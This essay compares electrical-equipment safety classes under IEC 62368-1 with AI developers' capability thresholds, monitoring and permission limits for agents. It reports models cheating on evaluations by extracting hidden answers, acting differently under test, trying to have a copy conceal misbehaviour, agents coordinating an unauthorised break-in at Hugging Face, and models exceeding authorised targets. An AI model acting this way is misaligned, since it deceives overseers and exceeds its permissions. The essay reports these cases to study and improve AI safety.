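The automated research threshold comes closest to a numerical limit. Suppose a developer normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods each year, for a ninefold improvement. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

The threshold is met only if AI doing the research, rather than more staff or computers, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling in the pace of progress, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much.

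The measurements are very close to the threshold of 2. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true value could be above or below 2. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

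In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) adds in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

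On 10 November Anthropic told the American financial regulator, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. In the filing, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic bases the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it has observed in current ones. In a safety report published a day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the report concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's future pace.

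A forecast gives Anthropic time to prepare. Benchmark scores describe research that has already happened, and Anthropic admitted in its filings that it noticed an earlier acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic has not told them which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects, and it stopped METR from publishing some of the forecasts.

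A manufacturer that declares a part class 3 has to fit the class 3 safeguards before it can claim compliance. Anthropic wrote in November that it was still working out what meeting its threshold implied. Some of the planned work was already under way or complete. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by 6 October the company had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the results of paying outsiders. The test covered only the classifiers that guard against biological weapons.

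*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a voluntary pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) adds that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay.

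### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three categories of capability and sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each. Each category therefore has three grades (below High, High and Critical), as IEC 62368-1 has three energy source classes.

| Category | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without people |
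| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully, or sustains progress at five times the speed of 2024 |

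OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that, in general, a model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, while one at the Critical level could open new routes. OpenAI also lists less understood abilities for which it is still developing tests, such as a model's ability to deliberately underperform in a test or copy itself without permission. It handles political persuasion under other policies.

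OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI also requires them during development, because the model could do harm inside the company before any customer uses it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's management decides.

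In August 2026, OpenAI had to work out how it would respond to a Critical model. That response was the least developed part of the framework when OpenAI published it in April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post from that month, points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what it would do.

### The first Critical models

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of tests and expert opinion. By 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the critical threshold and set out plans to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout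 training.

On 1 September, OpenAI said in a post called *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities. The company limited the full cyber features to a small group of testers and began releasing a restricted version of the model two days later.

In November OpenAI released two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the ratings from OpenAI's safety report:

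| Category | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical |
| Biology and chemistry | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | High | Below High |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model that OpenAI released to the public at the High level for self-improvement. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports some of the cyber tests. In one that involved exploiting recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, against 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. In tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, but no model solved the 15 hardest challenges or broke into a fully protected target.

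These results show that someone still has to interpret the word "Critical". The threshold concerns many well-protected systems, and the models succeeded against some and failed against others. IEC 62368-1 has a formula for turning a fan's speed and mass into a class, but there is none for turning a success rate of 53.5 per cent into a level.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which summarises a report in The Guardian, the model had to obtain the encrypted form of an administrator's password from a fictional company's network. It succeeded in all 12 attempts, at an average cost of about $168. The network was simpler than a real one and had no security staff watching for intruders, but AISI thought its results were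 more likely to underestimate the models than overestimate them.

Testing a model with its safeguards off is like measuring a charger's mains circuit without its case. It shows how dangerous the source is, but not how well the barriers in the released product work. Reports of the release differ on how strong those barriers are. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* warns that OpenAI had put on open sale capabilities that, two weeks earlier, only vetted security teams could use. But Infobae reports that OpenAI tightened the default limits so much that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, and UNIAN reports that users need separate vetting for the cyber functions.

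The PYMNTS warning therefore applies to people who can get past the limits. That is a real possibility, because both new models were easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra in early tests. OpenAI adjusted the models' refusals in response.

### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines them as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. Google DeepMind's approach to models that might undermine human control is more exploratory.

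AI developers do not agree on which dangers to grade. Google DeepMind has a manipulation threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, while OpenAI leaves persuasion out of its framework. Developers have to choose their domains by imagining how somebody, or the model itself, could cause a catastrophe, whereas IEC can start from a short list of energy forms that physicists settled long ago.

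Google DeepMind runs early warning tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level. The company then prepares security measures that make the weights harder to steal and deployment measures that make the model harder to misuse. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, it writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and its own governance bodies review the case. For some levels concerning AI research, it also does this before large-scale internal use.

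### The schemes beside the standard

| Element | Electronic equipment | AI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What someone grades | A form of energy, such as electricity or heat | A risk domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks |
| Where the line lies | A class limit, such as 60 volts DC for ES1 | A capability threshold, such as significant help to someone with basic technical training |
| What follows | Safeguards, such as insulation or a fire enclosure | Mitigations, such as classifiers, monitoring and protection of the weights |
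| Who may come closer | A skilled person, because of training or experience | A vetted user, because of trustworthiness and purpose |
| What to do in doubt | Declare the source class 3 without measuring it | Treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold |
| Who decides | The manufacturer, often with a test laboratory | The developer's management, sometimes with outside reviewers |

Under IEC 62368-1, a skilled person must know how to avoid being hurt. An AI developer worries more about what the user might do to others, so knowledge alone does not qualify a user. An expert in viruses who wants to make a weapon may be more dangerous than a beginner.

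OpenAI's announcement about Astra in August resembles a declaration of class 3, since the company acted before it was sure. Anthropic did something similar with an earlier threshold for AI research. It promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it did not first have to decide whether a model had reached the threshold. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but found this increasingly hard to establish and more subjective than it liked.

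Such a declaration mainly saves a manufacturer from taking measurements. An AI developer has more reason to resist a precautionary classification, because it may delay a release or make the product less useful to paying customers.

Test results also depend on elicitation, which is how well testers draw out a model's full ability. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It thought the omissions had probably not hidden much ability, and began to track such gaps.

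### Who can stop a product or a model

Manufacturers follow IEC 62368-1 largely to gain access to markets. The standard is not a law, but in the European Union a manufacturer has to show that mains equipment is safe before selling it, and testing against the European version is a common way to do so. Authorities can order unsafe products off the market. In the United States, employers generally have to use electrical equipment that a recognised laboratory has certified, and many retailers ask for the same certification.

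AI developers began with voluntary promises. Anthropic still calls its policy voluntary and can change it with its board's approval. Anthropic must get an outside review when a risk report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out important information. The reviewer publishes an opinion but cannot block the model.

GovAI describes the developers' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but this does not necessarily make their original promises binding, because a developer can write a separate document for the law. Anthropic does this, and Calvin complains that its legal framework is weaker than its voluntary policy and has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally.

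The EU's powers over AI models come closest to the powers regulators have over equipment. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal.

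The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Operations are easy to count, but their number only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is, much as IEC's limits on mass and height only roughly indicate how dangerous a falling television is.

Mathur reports that Amodei has proposed that public agencies or licensed companies test frontier models, and that regulators be able to block a model's release, training or internal use. Equipment regulators rarely need to restrict a product before its release, because an unsafe power supply on a manufacturer's test bench endangers only the people near it. But an AI model with internet access can attack computers elsewhere while its developer is still testing it.

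## Could AI capabilities be classed like energy sources?

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to grade AI capabilities using the method in IEC 62368-1, and no developer has tried the comparison below on a real model.

The standard covers the computers that run AI models, but only as electrical equipment. A server's mains input is ES3 whatever software the server runs. IEC explains that rules on functional safety would have had to cover computer processes and software, because the standard applies to computers that can control safety systems. IEC left those rules to another standard.

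Two existing schemes are similar to the energy source classes. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) classifies an AI system by what it controls, how much damage it could do, and how quickly people could notice and correct a mistake. It also gives the surrounding system an energy level, which is low for household appliances, medium for transport and high for nuclear power. But the energy level describes the machinery around the AI rather than the AI itself.

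*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes grading capabilities directly. It would divide the path towards an unacceptable capability into zones, so that developers could warn government AI safety institutes as their models moved through the zones. Unlike an energy class, which determines what barrier to build, a zone determines who receives information and how securely they must keep it.

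METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety frameworks, and every framework that METR studied for its first version in 2024 used capability thresholds. A threshold resembles a class limit, but IEC's method needs more than limits. It would carry over to AI only if these six things were true:

1. The harms form a short, closed list.
2. Each capability has a magnitude that belongs to the model.
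3. Limits can rest on measured effects on people.
4. Safeguards have a known strength and fail independently.
5. Nobody intends the harm.
6. A model stays in its class after the test.

### A short, closed list of harms

Frontier developers already grade only a short list of dangers. It is hard to show that the list is complete, because they have nothing like the physics behind IEC's forms of energy. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, points out that developers do not describe in detail any structured way of identifying hazards.

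The meaning of safety has also been expanding. Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that it has spread to less severe harms and to new kinds of harm. A committee could stop this by restricting its scope, as IEC did when it excluded electromagnetic fields and flammable liquids. It might, for example, grade only capabilities that could kill people or disable important computer systems. That would keep the list short by leaving out other harms.

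A committee could instead list the routes by which an AI model affects the world. Williams and Yampolskiy mention advice to people who then make decisions, direct control of machinery, and information systems such as social media bots. This list looks more like IEC's forms of energy, because a new model rarely adds a new route and a model with no output cannot hurt anyone.

The list can be closed in this way, but one of its entries, text that a person reads, is then too broad to measure. Such text can be a recipe, a fraud or instructions for a weapon. An electrical tester needs only voltage and current to tell a harmless source from a lethal one, while a tester of text would have to judge what it means and what the reader could do with it.

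### A magnitude that belongs to the model

Anyone with a suitable meter will measure the same output voltage from a charger. The best-known attempt at a similar number for AI models is METR's time horizon, which measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. METR gives models 228 software tasks and estimates how long each would take a professional, by timing people on most of the tasks and using expert estimates for the other 29 per cent.

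Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the calculation. METR's original method assumes that a model's chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes a person *t* minutes follows this formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

A more capable model generally has a higher α, while β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when *p* is 50 per cent, so the 50 per cent time horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

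For a model with α = 3 and β = 0.5, that is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The same model succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes, and 5 per cent of the time on tasks of about 63 hours. An employer who wants reliable work would care about the 80 per cent figure, but a criminal who can repeat a cyberattack cheaply might be content with 5 per cent. A committee would therefore have to choose the success rate before setting a limit.

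METR (2026) could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task forbade, which METR calls cheating. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depends on how METR scores such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
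| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, so a class boundary almost anywhere between them would put the same model in two classes. The right way to score an attempt also depends on the danger being graded. If a model steals the answer, that is little evidence of its skill as a researcher, but some evidence of its skill at breaking into computers.

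METR still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A tester classes a sharp edge in a similar way, using judgement informed by experience.

Part of the problem is that the tasks were too short. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 were designed to take a person 16 hours or more. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

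Results on the new tasks depended heavily on the kind of work. Models continued to improve exponentially at some tasks, but when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks that models can complete. His criticism matters for forecasts of automated research, but a model's performance in ordinary office work is a poor guide to what it could do for someone trying to misuse it.

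Longer tasks would not remove the effect of the scaffold, which is the software, tools and memory around a model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model with two scaffolds. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

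| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores were 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, but at different effort settings. At low effort, changing only the scaffold raised the score from 17.5 to 98 per cent. With the standard scaffold, the model did worse at low effort than with no reasoning effort, so a tester cannot assume that a higher setting always brings out more ability.

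OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how a scaffold can hide so much of a model's capability. ARC Prize's original scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support its explanation.

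Elicitation resembles the test in which an electrical tester adjusts a variable resistor to find the most power that a supply can deliver.

An electrical tester can see the power rise, reach a peak and fall again, but a tester of AI models can't know whether a better scaffold exists. The best score so far is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do. A class based on that score may be too low, which is more dangerous than one that is too high.

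The lack of a physical quantity matters less. Nguyen and Fithian stress that a time horizon is a statistical estimate, and their analysis of 26 models suggests that a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This is a problem for measuring how fast AI is progressing, but three classes need only an order and two boundaries. IEC 62368-1 classifies sharp edges without a unit.

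*Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay with the same title as Leveson's book, makes the more radical objection that no number for a model could be enough, because safety depends on the whole system around it. Its author has modelled AI loss-of-control risk for the British government. A charger is also part of a larger system, which includes the building's wiring and the user, but the IEC can class it because it can make fairly stable assumptions about the rest. AI testers would need equally stable assumptions about scaffolds, users and defences.

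### Limits taken from people

IEC's electrical limits come from data on how currents affect people. The nearest AI equivalent is uplift, the difference a model makes to what people can do. In a randomised trial of uplift published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues assigned 153 novices to do biological laboratory work with help from AI models or with ordinary internet access alone. Among those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the work, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others.

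This is better evidence about uplift than a model's score on a biology exam, because it measures what people managed to do. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that one group had more able members.

These percentages come from small numbers, though: 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. The trial found no benefit in completing the work, but models that nearly doubled the success rate could have produced the same result.

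The trial is also already out of date, because it used models from mid-2025. Unlike shock data, which stay valid for new products, the results of an uplift trial apply only to the models tested, and developers release new models faster than researchers can run large laboratory trials.

It would be unethical to let novices try to make a real weapon, so a committee would have to extrapolate from harmless laboratory work to a dangerous project. It would also have to extrapolate from beginners to an organised group.

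In a cyberattack, the defended computers correspond to the human body, but their susceptibility keeps changing. A program that exploits a flaw is dangerous until the owners of the affected computers install a patch, after which it may be useless. Nute's argument for lasting limits therefore does not apply to cyber capability. Those limits would have to change as defences change, even if the model stayed the same.

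Anthropic uses the AI models of 2023 as a fixed baseline for comparison, but the people and computers at risk can still change. A committee could set limits from trials if it gave each limit an expiry date, which IEC's voltage limits don't need.

### Safeguards of known strength

Reinforced insulation in a charger may have to withstand 4,000 volts for a minute. A developer can test a classifier similarly, by trying thousands of jailbreaks and counting how many work. But a high-voltage test exposes the insulation's weakest point even if testers don't know where it is, because the current breaks through there. With a classifier, testers have to work out where it might be weak, and the result covers only the attacks they tried.

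Adding a second classifier may help less than expected, because two classifiers can fail together, just as two barriers in a charger can. The classifiers are likely to make the same mistakes when developers train them on similar examples, and an attacker will keep looking for requests that fool both.

Safety engineers often picture layers of protection as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises this model for assuming that failures are random, when they depend on the structure of the system. For example, two safeguards may share training data, a software supplier or a manager in a hurry to release the product. The paper prefers designs with no point of danger to guard against, which is also IEC's first choice.

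The most promising answer is to combine safeguards that work in different ways. A prompt that gets past a classifier does not connect an isolated computer to the internet, and a bank can refuse a payment regardless of what the model has written. An engineer can specify and check the limits of both barriers. They restrict what a model can do, but they do not stop a person from using the information it provides.

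### Harm that somebody intends

IEC assumes that nobody sets out to create a danger. Williams and Yampolskiy's figures suggest that this assumption might hold for most AI incidents. They examined 92 reports in a public database and found some malicious intent in only eight. In three, people manipulated an AI system into showing offensive material. Two were hacks, and one was a fake video and audio recording of a public official. In the other two, which involved a video game and rival Wikipedia editing programs, the AI itself could be seen as malicious.

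The count dates from 2021, before chatbots like today's existed, and it gives every incident equal weight. Developers set their thresholds for rare catastrophes, where a single deliberate attack could do more harm than all the accidents combined.

Williams and Yampolskiy estimate the greatest damage an AI component could cause by imagining that a human enemy has taken control of it. Their estimate therefore does not depend on guessing whether anyone will want to misuse the component.

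The estimated severity depends on which other safeguards the assessor assumes will work. In the paper's example, an AI component controls the cooling of a nuclear power station. If it malfunctions but the backup system works, the station might lose only a day's production. If the backup also fails, the station could lose its reactor core, and if the containment fails too, the accident could harm millions of people.

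An attacker could disable all three on the same day, which undermines the reasoning behind IEC's single-fault tests and the rule that two barriers are enough.

AI capabilities are also harder to grade because a model may behave differently when it is tested, whereas a capacitor discharges the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught such behaviour, but would worry if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

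### A class that lasts after the test

A manufacturer can certify a charger and then build a million more to the same design. But an AI model may get further training after its test, and customers may connect it to tools that the developer never tried. The Astra results show that a model's performance can rise greatly without any change to its weights, so a customer with a better scaffold could move a model into a higher class without the developer's knowledge.

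IEC 62368-1 limits the power that a product's socket can deliver to unknown equipment. An AI developer could similarly limit what a model can access, but limiting what it can work out is much harder.

AI capabilities are also harder to grade this way when many copies of a model are running. A hundred ES1 chargers in an office are still ES1, as long as nobody wires their outputs in series. But if one copy of a model has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into a system, the chance that at least one of 20 copies succeeds is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming their attempts are independent.

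Copies can also work together. In August 2026, METR reported on a cyber evaluation in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act through software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Testing one agent alone would not have shown what the group could do.

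*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) treats a mismatch between a model and its safeguards as a hazard in itself. The safeguards must match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. If they fall short, the system must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model to what they can cover. Detecting the mismatch requires measuring the model well, but an operator can restrict the model's activities without such a measurement.

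### Grading what a system may do

Williams and Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that the harm from current AI was limited by the power people put directly under its control. For an agent, that power includes the money it may spend, the passwords and keys it holds, the networks it can reach and how long it may run without review. An operator can set these limits outside the model and check them without eliciting the model's full ability.

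Suppose an office uses an agent to order supplies. A scheme with three permission classes might look like this, with limits invented for the example:

| Permission | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending by all copies together | Up to $50 a day | Up to $1,000 a day | More than $1,000 a day |
| Credentials | Read the stock list | Change records that staff can restore | Delete backups or give others access |
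| Network | One supplier's ordering page | A list of approved sites | The open internet |
| Time without review | Up to 10 minutes | Up to 8 hours | More than 8 hours |
| Worst expected result | A nuisance | A loss the office can put right | A lasting loss or harm to outsiders |
| Safeguard | None | A person approves each day's actions | A person approves each action, and a separate system blocks forbidden ones |

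The agent's class is the highest it gets in any of the first four rows, because a low spending limit, for example, does not stop it from deleting files. This differs from the ES classes, where a low voltage can make up for a high current.

IEC's three sets of conditions work well for spending. Suppose the agent's software stops it at $40 a day, and the bank separately limits its payment card to $800. In normal use, the spending is class 1. The tester then disables the software limit, and the agent can spend $800, which is within class 2. IEC's general definition allows a class 1 source to reach class 2 levels after a single fault, so the spending stays in class 1.

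If the card's limit were $5,000, the same fault would put the spending in class 3, even if the agent had never spent more than $40. The office could correct this by asking the bank for a lower limit. Nobody would need to know which model runs the agent to apply the fault test or lower the limit.

The classes also help the office weigh convenience against the safeguards it requires. If the office wants the agent to place a $600 order, the agent needs class 2 permissions, and somebody has to approve the day's actions. If the agent may also search the open internet for cheaper suppliers, it moves to class 3, and the office needs two safeguards. The manager may decide that the savings don't justify the extra safeguard.

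The spending limit has to cover all copies together. Ten agents with a limit of $40 a day each could spend $400 a day, which would be class 2, even though each one alone would be class 1.

### Where the permission classes fail

An agent in class 1 can still answer questions. It could tell an employee how to make a poison without spending money, changing records or visiting a forbidden site. The employee would supply the money, materials and time. Permission classes therefore do little about the biological and chemical dangers for which developers set some of their most important thresholds. To address those dangers, someone still has to grade what information the model can provide and explain.

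Money can also be a poor measure of harm, much as mass is for a falling television. A mistaken $20 order wastes $20 if an office gets the wrong printer ink, but it could kill a patient if a clinic gets the wrong drug. A committee would need different limits for different workplaces, and somebody would have to foresee what could go wrong in each.

An agent can also use its permissions to gain more. If it may read an email inbox, it might use the inbox to reset another account's password and gain credentials that nobody meant to give it. Nothing limits this the way conservation of energy limits an electronic circuit, which can turn 5 volts into thousands but can't continuously deliver more power than it receives. Checking for such gains is harder than checking every pair of terminals, because a capable agent might find a chain that involves four or five permissions.

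An agent may also ignore the limits set for it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did in the test.

That is a large improvement, but it comes from OpenAI's own test, and a result of zero does not prove that the behaviour never happens. If such a test had 100 independent cases, zero occurrences would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. The test also measures whether the model tries to exceed its limits, not whether it could.

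The barriers therefore have to be strong enough to contain the model behind them. IEC's tester can push the straight test finger with the same 30 newtons every time because people's hands don't get stronger over time. But software barriers have to get stronger as models get better at finding flaws. An operator can set the agent's permissions without measuring its abilities, but has to estimate those abilities to know whether the limits will hold.
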